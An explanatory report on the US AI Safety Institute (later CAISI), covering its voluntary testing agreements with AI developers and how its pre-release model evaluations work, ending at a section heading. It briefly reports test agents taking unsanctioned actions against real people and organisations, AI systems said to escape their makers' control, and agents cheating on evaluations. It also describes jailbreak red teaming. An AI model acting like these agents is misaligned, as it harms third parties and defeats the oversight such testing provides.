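# The US AI Safety Institute and CAISI: agreements with AI developers and model evaluations

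## Why and how the US government began testing AI models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small unit of the US Department of Commerce that tests advanced AI models, often before their developers release them to the public. It began in late 2023, under President Joe Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). President Donald Trump's administration kept the unit, renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and renamed it again in autumn 2026. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. The unit works by agreement with developers and has no power to make them take part. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in 2026, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported.

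### The case for testing before release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It may draft letters, write software and answer questions in organic chemistry. Its developer trains it on a very large body of text, code and other material, then has to find out what it can do, largely by experiment, and is surprised by some of its abilities.

Many of these abilities are equally useful for good and bad purposes. A model that can find a flaw in a widely used program can help the program's maintainer fix it or help an intruder break in. A model that can explain why a virus culture failed can help a vaccine laboratory or someone who wants a weapon, and both may ask exactly the same question. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which set out CAISI's tasks in 2025, names cybersecurity, biosecurity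 and chemical weapons as the risks the unit should focus on.

Testing can give officials an estimate of how much a model adds to what people could already do, which researchers call "uplift", though it cannot stop a useful skill from also being used for harm. Releasing a model changes little if its advice on pathogens only repeats a textbook, but officials benefit from knowing early if it lets a novice do what used to take a trained specialist. Researchers have not settled how to measure uplift. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), still a first draft of good practice, invited public comment in November 2026.

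Testing before release matters because a release is hard to undo. A developer can withdraw or change a model that runs on its own servers, but people will already have used it. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can keep a copy permanently. According to Axios, officials' motive in 2026 was to understand what a powerful model means for security before it reaches the market, even though the administration was set on speeding up AI.

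Developers test their own models, some extensively, but a company that does so is judging its own product while facing close competition and depending on the release for revenue. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) contrasts this with the car industry. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national safety standards, whereas the AI industry has largely had to police itself. Crash testers, however, can draw on decades of injury data and broadly agree on what a bad result looks like. People who test AI models are still developing their measurement tools, which is part of the argument for giving the job to a measurement agency.

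Government testers can also draw on knowledge that companies lack. Sometimes it takes people with security clearances to judge whether an answer about a nerve agent or a power grid would help an attacker. US AISI set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce for this purpose. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists experts from the defense, energy and homeland security departments and the National Security Agency among the taskforce's members.

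An evaluation is a structured test in which the tester gives a model a set of tasks, scores the results and usually compares them with those of other models or people. Many evaluations test an agent, which is a model that runs in a loop with software tools so that it can take many steps towards a goal. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as training it to refuse them and filtering users' inputs and the model's outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should have blocked. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, and with AI models much of it involves searching for jailbreaks. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks.

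Testers who want to know the most harmful things a model can do often try to remove its safeguards first, while those testing the safeguards leave them on and try to defeat them. The two tests can suggest different levels of danger, since a very capable model with strong safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker model with none.

### From voluntary commitments to an institute

On 21 July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). Among other things, the companies promised to test new systems before release for risks such as biological and cyber misuse, partly with the help of independent experts. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. The commitments carried no penalties,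 and each company could decide for itself which independent experts to use and how much testing was enough.

In Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, President Biden directed NIST to write guidelines for evaluating and red teaming AI models. The order also used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense, to require developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and share their red teaming results. The threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training, which probably no model on the market had reached at the time.

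Vice President Kamala Harris announced the new institute two days later, on 1 November, while governments were meeting in Britain for the first AI Safety Summit. According to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki page and a weaker source than the official ones, Elizabeth Kelly became director in February 2024 and the initial budget was $10 million. The budget seems not to have grown since, as ABC News put it at $10 million a year in November 2026, about an eighth of what the institute's British counterpart receives.

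Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST to do work that the 2023 order had assigned to her department. Congress had not passed a law to create it, and the order does not mention an AI safety institute. Axios writes that the order established the institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* is more exact, saying only that the founding came "following" the order.

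When Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, he removed the legal basis for compulsory reporting. The institute survived because a commerce secretary had set it up by decision, which also means that another secretary can rename, redirect or close it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes this period as the removal of "overreaching and harmful AI policies". According to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), the institute narrowly escaped major cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting office, and both Republicans and Democrats had regarded its work as important.

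Britain had started its own AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) in the same month as the Americans. On 1 April 2024 Raimondo and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed a partnership between the two institutes, which agreed to develop tests together, exchange staff and information, and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly available model. This was a considerable help to the new American unit, which had little money, because the British institute was better funded and had begun testing earlier. In August 2024 US AISI signed its first memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave it access to major new models before and after release. NIST said that US AISI would work closely with UK AISI on its feedback to the two companies. The partnership has continued through changes of government and name on both sides (UK AISI became the AI Security Institute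 in February 2025). NIST's list of the unit's news includes joint exercises with the British from before and after US AISI became CAISI.

### What NIST can and cannot do

NIST (2026) describes itself as "the nation's lead agency for measurement science and standards". It calibrates instruments, sells reference materials that laboratories use to check their measurements, and helps industries agree on technical standards. These standards are written specifications that companies adopt because customers, insurers or other firms expect them to. NIST does not regulate, so companies may ignore its guidelines unless another body makes them binding.

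The same limits apply to the testing unit. CAISI cannot license a model, block or delay its release, or fine the company that made it. It cannot demand access to a model, so if a developer declines to take part, CAISI can test only what any customer could use or download. The U.S. Department of Commerce statement lists the unit's tasks as making voluntary agreements with developers, helping industry write voluntary standards, leading unclassified evaluations and coordinating with other agencies, and does not mention enforcement.

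CAISI's findings can still have consequences, because other parts of government can compel developers to act. The statement mentions one, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls and is in the same department. A developer may also prefer to have a friendly tester find a weakness before release than an attacker find it afterwards. But this influence is indirect and depends on who sees the findings and what they choose to do. When Lutnick reorganized the unit in 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the plan and added that lawmakers now had to make sure the unit had "sufficient resources and authority" for its mission.

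Trump, too, has so far relied on companies' promises. In September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, he asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a new voluntary safety pact. By early November, his administration had not said how it would check that they complied, according to ABC News. The basic arrangement was still the same as in July 2023, except that the government now had its own testing unit.

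### Three names for one unit

On 3 June 2025, Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a changed mission. Axios had reported in late May that the new name would be the "Center for AI Safety and Leadership", but the final name left out the word "safety". The unit stayed within NIST.

The third name came from Trump's dislike of the word "artificial". He had told the UN General Assembly that it made the technology sound fake, and he then asked his social media followers to vote on two alternatives (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). On 29 September 2026 he signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House announced the same day in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Federal agencies must now write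 "super intelligence", or SI, in their letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Older rules, contracts and grants are exempt.

This can mislead readers of the unit's recent documents who don't know the background. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human being, but the order uses it for whatever US law already defines as artificial intelligence. NIST's "SI systems" are therefore the same models as before. Stanciuc notes, however, that Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate.

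The testing unit became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) between 29 September and 12 October 2026, though the exact day is unclear. Trump signed the order on 29 September, and NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's long-standing topic page on AI, shows a revision the next day. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was using the new name by 12 October.

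It changed very little else on paper. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks as Lutnick's 2025 statement, nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other notable difference is that the new list names "NIST staff", rather than NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, as a partner in work on standards.

In this report, "US AISI" means the unit before June 2025, and "CAISI" means the unit since then. "CAISI" also covers the months after the second renaming, because the two later names differ by a single letter and cover the same work.

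## What the agreements commit each side to

CAISI cannot require developers to provide their models, so its early access to frontier systems depends on voluntary testing agreements. Under these agreements, a developer gives government evaluators access to a model, usually before its public release, and the evaluators test it and share their findings with the developer. Five companies are known to have signed one. Neither the government nor the companies seem to have published the full text of any agreement, so public information about the terms comes from brief announcements, company statements and press reports.

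### The memoranda of August 2024

US AISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. Both were memoranda of understanding, which are written statements of how two parties intend to work together and usually have no legal force. NIST said the agreements covered US AISI's access to "major new models" before and after release, and joint research on how to measure a model's abilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. US AISI also planned to work with UK AISI to give the companies feedback on how to make their models safer.

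Access after release can still be useful even though the public can use the model by then, because developers often update models and users find jailbreaks that no tester thought of. Evaluators may also want a version without the usual filters, which ordinary customers cannot get.

By then, sixteen companies had joined the White House's 2023 voluntary commitments. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* pointed out that the memoranda went further. They named one tester, instead of letting each company choose, and gave it standing access to the models. UK AISI had recently set a precedent by testing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and sharing the results with US AISI.

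Varghese reported the companies' reactions for Reuters in *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing*. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, said the institute would use its expertise to "rigorously test our models before widespread deployment". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, hoped the work would become a framework for the rest of the world.

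US AISI announced the agreements while California's legislature was voting on SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that failed to comply. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August and the Senate approved it the next day, the same day as the announcement, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024). OpenAI, Google and Meta had all written to California lawmakers with objections.

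Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the agreement on X and added that it was "important that this happens at the national level", according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. Jackson plausibly reads this as an indirect criticism of the bill, since Kwon had argued in a letter to its author a week earlier that the federal government should regulate frontier models. But the agreements are weak evidence that both companies were trying to stop SB 1047, because Anthropic, which signed the same kind of memorandum on the same day, had already told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom vetoed the bill a month later.

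### What kind of document a memorandum is

Jackson calls the memoranda non-binding, as the term "memorandum" usually implies. If one party breaks a contract, the other can ask a court for damages or, sometimes, for an order to perform. The label alone does not settle whether a document is a contract, because American courts look at its wording and at whether the parties meant to bind themselves. A largely non-binding memorandum can also contain a binding clause, and here it would most likely cover confidentiality, because a company takes a real risk when it hands over an unreleased model. Even without such a clause, the company has some protection, because federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority can face prosecution.

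CAISI has signed a more formal agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes open-source software for secure computing between organizations. NIST announced it in *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. Congress created cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) in the 1980s so that federal laboratories could work with outside partners. The parties can settle in advance who will own any inventions, and the laboratory can keep some results confidential for up to five years. NIST gave no reason in its announcements for using memoranda with the model developers.

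A memorandum is even less like a licence, which a company must have to do something legally, such as run a nuclear power plant. Release approval is granted for each product. A drug maker, for example, cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has judged it safe and effective. CAISI grants neither licences nor release approvals, and it does not certify that models are safe. When a company mentions in a system card that CAISI tested its model, it discloses that a test took place and may report what the test found, but this does not mean that the government approved the release.

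### The renegotiation and the agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* also disclosed that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the White House strategy of July 2025. A spokesperson told Axios that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships, which began in 2024, were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". Neither statement gave a date for the renegotiation, which presumably ended after the White House published the plan.

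OpenAI and Anthropic had signed their agreements by August 2024, when the agreements were announced (MeriTalk). Some accounts wrongly date the signing to September 2025, probably because on 25 September 2025 NIST (2025) described work already under way between CAISI and the two companies on security flaws in their systems. NIST also pointed readers to the companies' blog posts about the fixes.

The 2026 agreements again cover testing before and after release and related research, but NIST described the testing in more detail. Developers "frequently" give CAISI versions of a model with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from across government may take part. NIST also wanted the agreements to encourage "voluntary product improvements" and help officials understand AI's capabilities and the state of international competition. It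 said the agreements were drafted with enough flexibility to respond quickly as AI advances.

Much of this wording describes permission or habit. Evaluators "may" participate, the agreements "support" classified testing, and developers "frequently" hand over models without safeguards. A developer might therefore be free to withhold such a version of a particular model. Press accounts have sometimes made the terms sound firmer. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that CAISI would test the models in classified environments, as though this were settled for all of them. The same article called the three new agreements renegotiated, but only the older ones had been.

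In 2024, NIST announced the first memoranda as agreements on "AI safety research", but its 2026 announcement is about national security and AI security and does not use the word "safety". NIST also did not mention UK AISI this time, although UK AISI was still involved. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft announced an agreement with UK AISI alongside the one with CAISI, and named "large-scale public safety risks" among the things it wanted to reduce. The change in wording may therefore reflect the administration's preferences more than any change in the tests.

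### Evaluators from other agencies

Agencies outside the Commerce Department take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which US AISI set up in November 2024 and chaired. Its first members included the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the National Security Agency (NSA), ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST.

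The members write new tests together, assess risks to national security and carry out joint red teaming. Their subjects include nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The members also contribute specialists, equipment and other resources, so a small unit does not need to hire an expert in each subject. The Energy Department's laboratories, for example, include those that design American nuclear weapons.

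Because of the taskforce, a company that signs an agreement with a measurement agency may also be agreeing to let military or intelligence staff work with a version of its model that has no safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic signed almost three months before US AISI announced the taskforce, and in August 2024 NIST mentioned only the British institute as a partner in the work. It is unclear whether the original memoranda allowed other agencies to take part or whether the parties later renegotiated this point.

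### What the public terms leave open

The table below compares NIST's disclosures about the first memoranda with its disclosures about the May 2026 agreements. The renegotiated OpenAI and Anthropic memoranda may resemble the May 2026 agreements, but no one has confirmed this.

| Term | August 2024 (OpenAI, Anthropic) | May 2026 (Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | "Major new models", without a definition | Frontier models, without a definition |
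| Notice before release | Some access before release; no number of days | The same |
| Length of access | Continues after release; no end date | The same |
| Depth of access | No details | Often a version with reduced or removed safeguards; no details on access to weights |
| Who may test | US AISI, with UK AISI helping on feedback | CAISI and evaluators from other agencies |
| Control over publication | No details | No details |
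| Duty to act on findings | None disclosed | None disclosed; improvements are "voluntary" |
| Consequence of refusing access | None disclosed | None disclosed |

For the testers, the lack of a known notice period is probably the most serious gap. They can run an automated set of questions in a day or two, but a study of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work takes weeks. Depth of access matters nearly as much. Testers who have the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, but those who can only send prompts to the developer's servers have to work around its refusals. Outsiders cannot judge a company's claim that it "worked with CAISI" without knowing how long CAISI had access and whether the model it tested had safeguards.

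Freedom-of-information law may eventually fill some of these gaps, but the best-documented request concerns a document separate from CAISI's agreements. In *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), the non-profit Protect Democracy asked four federal offices, not including NIST, for a framework that the White House had drawn up for reviewing models before release. El-Mallawany (2026), in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion*, told a federal court on 1 September that none of the four offices had produced any records.

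### Releasing a model without a test

A company with a memorandum would break no federal law by releasing a major new model without showing it to CAISI, because no federal law requires a government test before release. Even the reporting rules in Biden's revoked 2023 order did not make developers wait for the government's opinion. The company would very probably not be breaking a contract either.

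It is harder to say whether the company has breached the agreement. NIST described the memorandum's purpose as giving the unit access before release, so a company that released a flagship model without providing that access would be acting against that purpose. But the company might argue that the model was a variant of one CAISI had already tested, and so not "major". The text might also include only a statement that the company "intends" to provide access. Without the text, outsiders could not tell whether the company had breached the agreement or relied on an exception it allows.

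If the company gives CAISI access on Thursday afternoon, it has done everything the public description calls for. Even if CAISI finds a dangerous ability that evening, the company can still release the model on Friday, because NIST has never said that a release must wait for results. A signatory therefore faces no known legal penalty for releasing an untested model, and releasing a barely tested one arguably keeps to the terms.

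It would still risk its relationship with the government, parts of which have real powers. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law against two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Protect Democracy describes this as an order to suspend access worldwide within ninety minutes. According to The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026), the order was instead to bar foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not apply the order in practice. The department later restored access to one of the models for selected organizations, and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had signed a memorandum nearly two years earlier, so signing one evidently does not protect a company from this kind of order.

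### Who has signed since

Quartz (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that by late June 2026 Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to give CAISI advance access. Officials were pressing the company by email, and a Meta spokesperson said the company expected to reach an agreement soon. Neither Meta nor Amazon appears to have announced an agreement since then, although either could have signed one without announcing it.

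Meta has joined other arrangements that are easy to confuse with CAISI's. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a separate voluntary review for "covered frontier models". The law firm King & Spalding called the order his second administration's most comprehensive action on AI governance to date in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Participating developers then offer those models to the government for up to 30 days before giving "trusted partners" early access. Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the companies that agreed to the resulting framework at the White House in early August, according to Fortune's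 *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The administration does not plan to publish the framework.

In September Meta also signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, the pact that came out of Trump's call for self-policing. The other signatories were Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls. A company can join both arrangements without having a testing agreement with CAISI.

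### The argument over voluntary terms

One argument for voluntary terms is that they can be agreed quickly. US AISI had its first two agreements ten months after Vice President Harris announced the institute. Congress has still not passed a law requiring tests before release, and Newsom vetoed California's bill. The compulsory reporting in Biden's order ended when the next president took office, but the memoranda survived the change. Voluntary agreements were slower to reach other developers, however. CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI twenty months after the first two, and Meta had still not signed one after that, whereas a law would have covered all of them at the same time.

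Supporters also value flexibility. A law that defines a dangerous model by the amount of computing used to train it may be out of date within a few years, as developers learn to train equally capable models with less. CAISI and a company can simply rewrite a memorandum. Opponents can reply that a legislature could let an agency set and revise the threshold, and that flexible terms are as easy to weaken as to strengthen. CAISI renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic memoranda without publishing either version, so outsiders cannot tell whether the changes weakened or strengthened the terms.

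I think the argument about access is better than either of these because it has a record to support it. NIST counted more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, and companies often supplied versions without safeguards. A law might secure the right to see a model, but good testing also needs the developer's engineers to explain how the model works and to fix the testers' access when it breaks. People tend to help a research partner more willingly than an inspector. But banks open their books to federal examiners, and drug makers hand over their trial data, because the law requires it. It is hard to know how much AI developers would hold back under a similar law, since no American government has tried one. Developers could also still cooperate beyond what such a law required.

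Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told Nextgov/FCW that frontier AI evaluation should happen at the federal level because national security is at stake, and that CAISI was the right place for companies to come together voluntarily. The argument for federal testing is persuasive, since a state cannot easily assemble its own nuclear weapons experts. But it does not support keeping the testing voluntary, because Congress could leave it in CAISI and make it compulsory.

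Critics of voluntary agreements object that the companies with the most to hide can decline to sign, and that a company that has signed can choose not to submit a model that might embarrass it. So far, nearly all of the largest American developers have signed. The Next Web described the dealings with Meta as "pressure rather than penalty", and the pressure seemed to be working. But the government had just forced a competitor's models offline, and a future administration may not apply any pressure. Officials may also pay less attention to smaller companies until one of them builds something dangerous.

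The other main objection is that nobody has to act on the findings. The reply is that OpenAI and Anthropic made fixes in 2025, which NIST described as "concrete security improvements" resulting from the work of CAISI and UK AISI. These fixes are real, but a company has its own reasons to repair a security hole, and the repair may take its engineers only a few days. It would face a much harder choice if evaluators found that a model gave serious help with a biological weapon and the only remedy was to delay the release for months while rivals went ahead. No such case is public. The fixes therefore show that developers act on findings when doing so is fairly easy, but they don't address the critics' main fear about harder cases.

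A less familiar objection is that voluntary terms do not restrain the government either. A testing law could say which models it covers, what standard officials must apply and how a company can appeal. Without one, officials can use informal pressure or powers that Congress granted for other purposes. According to Protect Democracy, OpenAI agreed through informal talks in June 2026 to limit its new models to partners that the government had vetted. The group worries that companies' donations to Trump's political causes could influence who gets favorable treatment, but it offers no evidence that this has happened. Some of the demand for firmer rules now comes from industry. El-Mallawany notes that Anthropic's chief executive has said any government power over the release of models should come with third-party assessment and protection against political favoritism.

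## How a test before release is run

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of a model before its developer releases it. The evaluators may publish their results after the release, and the released version may differ slightly from the one they tested. The best-documented examples are the joint evaluations that US AISI and UK AISI ran in late 2024 on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Each institute ran its own tests, and staff from both worked together on the methods and on interpreting the findings. The Sonnet evaluation covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards, and the o1 evaluation covered all of these except safeguards.

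### The procedure

US AISI and UK AISI describe the procedure in their technical report on Sonnet. Anthropic gave them access to the model for a limited period before its release. Staff first ran trials on a "development set" of practice tasks that did not count towards the results. They checked the output by hand for anything that might have made the model seem less able than it was, and fixed the problems they found in the prompts and software environments. They then ran the full set of tests, reviewed the results, corrected a few remaining bugs and wrote up their findings. Anthropic received the initial findings before it released the model.

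Many of the repairs were mundane. For some biology questions, US AISI gave the model a programming tool for working with DNA sequences. Staff saw in the trial logs that the model kept making the same errors, such as mishandling special characters in its input, and they adjusted the tool to prevent this. A model that makes such an error may still know a great deal about DNA, and a user could probably fix the error in a few minutes. Testers therefore have to make similar fixes to learn what users will be able to do.

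The separate practice tasks protect against overestimating the model, which would happen if testers adjusted a prompt until the model solved a task and then counted that task. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published two days after Sonnet's release, describes this separation as standard practice in machine learning.

The separation was not perfect, however. After its full run of hacking tasks, UK AISI fixed a Python tool that had been timing out and added the target machine's name to the prompt. It also accepted some correct answers that the model had submitted in the wrong format because the instructions were ambiguous. Each correction seems reasonable, but testers who look for bugs mainly among the failures will mostly find bugs that lowered the score.

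The early version of o1 that OpenAI supplied for testing had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so US AISI and UK AISI (2024) changed their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. Some problems remained after the full run, so staff went back to the development set to reduce them further, then ran all the tests again.

Because its access to a model is short, UK AISI tries to do as much as possible beforehand. It designs, reviews and approves its experiments and drafts the report, leaving only adjustments for the particular model.

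Reading the output by hand has become harder since 2024 because agents now work longer and leave much longer transcripts. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025) reviewed 6,390 transcripts and found refusals and faulty tool use, both of which can make a model look weaker than it is. NIST warned in December 2025 that manual review can take too much time and that spot checks may miss rare behavior such as cheating. CAISI has built an AI tool to search its old transcripts for cheating. It has also begun to turn its experience with developers into written guidance. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) introduced a draft guide to choosing, running and reporting automated tests.

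### How an agent works through a task

A language model only produces text, so testers need software that turns its text into actions. In one of UK AISI's hacking tasks, for example, the prompt gives the address of a server and asks the model to find the "flag" there, which is usually a random string hidden somewhere in the system. The software then repeats these steps:

1. It sends the model a prompt with the task, a description of the available tools and a record of everything the agent has done so far.
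2. The model writes out some reasoning and ends with a proposed action, such as a command to list the files on the server.
3. The software runs that command in a sandbox, a virtual computer that is meant to be sealed off from other systems.
4. It adds the result to the record and goes back to the first step.

The loop ends when the agent submits the flag or runs out of steps. US AISI's hacking tests allowed up to 100 messages per attempt, with one tool call in each. Its AI development tests allowed up to 60, and the submission tool returned an error until the agent had used a third of them, which discouraged it from giving up early.

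The agents could use a command line, run Python and create or edit files. For hacking tasks they also had Ghidra, a tool for working out what a program does without its source code. The choice of tools can change the results considerably. The upgraded Sonnet did much better on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it could run its own analysis. US AISI argued that testing with tools is more realistic in such cases because real users often have similar tools.

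Evaluators seal a sandbox more or less tightly depending on the task. The agents in US AISI's AI development tests could use the internet, for instance to install software. Keeping agents isolated has since become a serious problem because they are more capable. According to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, agents in a routine hacking test in 2026 took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". UK AISI later changed its test security and acknowledged that work remained.

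### Four methods

*Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, by US AISI and UK AISI, lists four methods, including agent tasks and question answering, which is the simplest. The model answers questions on a subject, another model usually grades the answers, and a person who knows the correct answers checks the grading. This tests a wide range of knowledge with few resources, but a model can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question correctly by ruling out the other options. A model that knows the answers may also not be much help to someone doing laboratory work.

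In expert probing, a specialist works alongside the model to find out where it gets stuck. UK AISI wanted to know how little human help a model needed to finish a task it had failed alone. The specialist could add hints to the prompt or edit the model's output during the task to put it back on track. In one task, which involved tampering with a website's cookies, the upgraded Sonnet sometimes suggested the right weakness but could not exploit it. An automated test would have recorded only this failure. The specialist then gave the model the correct strategy and an outline of the code, and it still failed to write a working attack.

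To test Sonnet's safeguards, machine learning experts red teamed the model with publicly available jailbreaks and, at UK AISI, some privately developed ones.

The o1 test included no red teaming but drew on more of the government's own experts. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the hacking tasks and assessed how realistic and difficult the tasks were. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology, according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

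Neither summary lists an uplift study, in which people attempt a task with and without the model's help. In 2024, UK AISI planned to start with automated tests, which take one to two weeks including checking and reporting, and to add slower methods, such as uplift studies, if the results were worrying.

### Comparing a model with its predecessors

A score is hard to interpret alone, so the institutes gave many of the same tasks to reference models that were already available. For the upgraded Sonnet, these were the June 2024 version of Sonnet and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. For o1, they were the same three models and the upgraded Sonnet. The public had been using GPT-4o and the older Sonnet for months. If a new model does no better than those two at a dangerous task, its release probably adds little to the danger from that task.

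US AISI and UK AISI warn against using the same numbers to rank the models, for two reasons. First, they had tuned their agents particularly for the two versions of Sonnet, which may have put the OpenAI models at a disadvantage unrelated to their underlying ability. The tuning was sensible for a safety test, because a set-up that suits the new model is the most likely to reveal a dangerous jump in ability. Second, every model had the same number of attempts and messages, regardless of cost. If one model costs a fifth as much to run as another, its users can afford five times as many attempts, and the published scores do not take this into account.

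The set of reference models also varies by test. In the Sonnet report, US AISI's results for AI development include the older Sonnet and GPT-4o but not o1-preview, so "the best reference model" does not always mean the best of all three.

Two published scores suggest how much a test's set-up may matter. The upgraded Sonnet averaged 57% on US AISI's AI development tasks in November 2024. In the o1 report a month later, the best reference model scored 49% on the same collection, although the reference models included the upgraded Sonnet. US AISI may have left Sonnet out of that comparison. If it didn't, Sonnet's score had fallen by at least eight points. When UK AISI described a joint test of agents in July 2025, it cited a similar lesson from earlier international exercises, that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

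### Versions, dates and what a test certifies

The version that evaluators test may differ from the one that customers get. In the Sonnet report, the institutes use the public version's name for the model, but note that they tested a pre-deployment version and that an updated one might give different results. There may have been little or no difference for Sonnet, but there clearly was for o1, since the tested version had trouble with tools and lacked some of the safeguards planned for release. US AISI and UK AISI make no claims about how other versions would perform. Both tests still count as pre-deployment evaluations, but the o1 results are weaker evidence about the product OpenAI sold.

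UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which resemble the final model and are available earlier. This would give testers more time, but they would have to show that the proxy was similar enough to the final model. In 2024 the institute said that how to define "similar" was an open scientific question.

The institutes published their reports after the models were released. Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the report followed on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the report followed on 18 December. Both companies had seen the initial findings before release, but the public had not. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* mentions the joint test in one sentence of its introduction. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions that the institutes had tested "a version of the o1 model" and that the card does not include their evaluations.

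Early access does not always lead to a test before release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can carry out tasks on a computer. CAISI used that time to learn how the system was built, and red-teamed it after the release.

The release date can be unclear. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that in June 2026 OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers approved by the Trump administration. A test during that limited release would come before the public release but after some customers had started using the model.

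In both reports, the institutes wrote that readers should not take the results as a sign that a model is "safe or appropriate for release". They had measured a few kinds of ability at one point in time, with methods that were still changing. The risk also depends on factors the tests did not cover, such as who wants to misuse a model and how well its developer watches for misuse. UK AISI wrote in October 2024 that the science was too young for independent tests to serve as certificates of safety. The institute had only begun to work out thresholds, the levels of ability that should trigger action.

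### Whether short or shallow access understates a model

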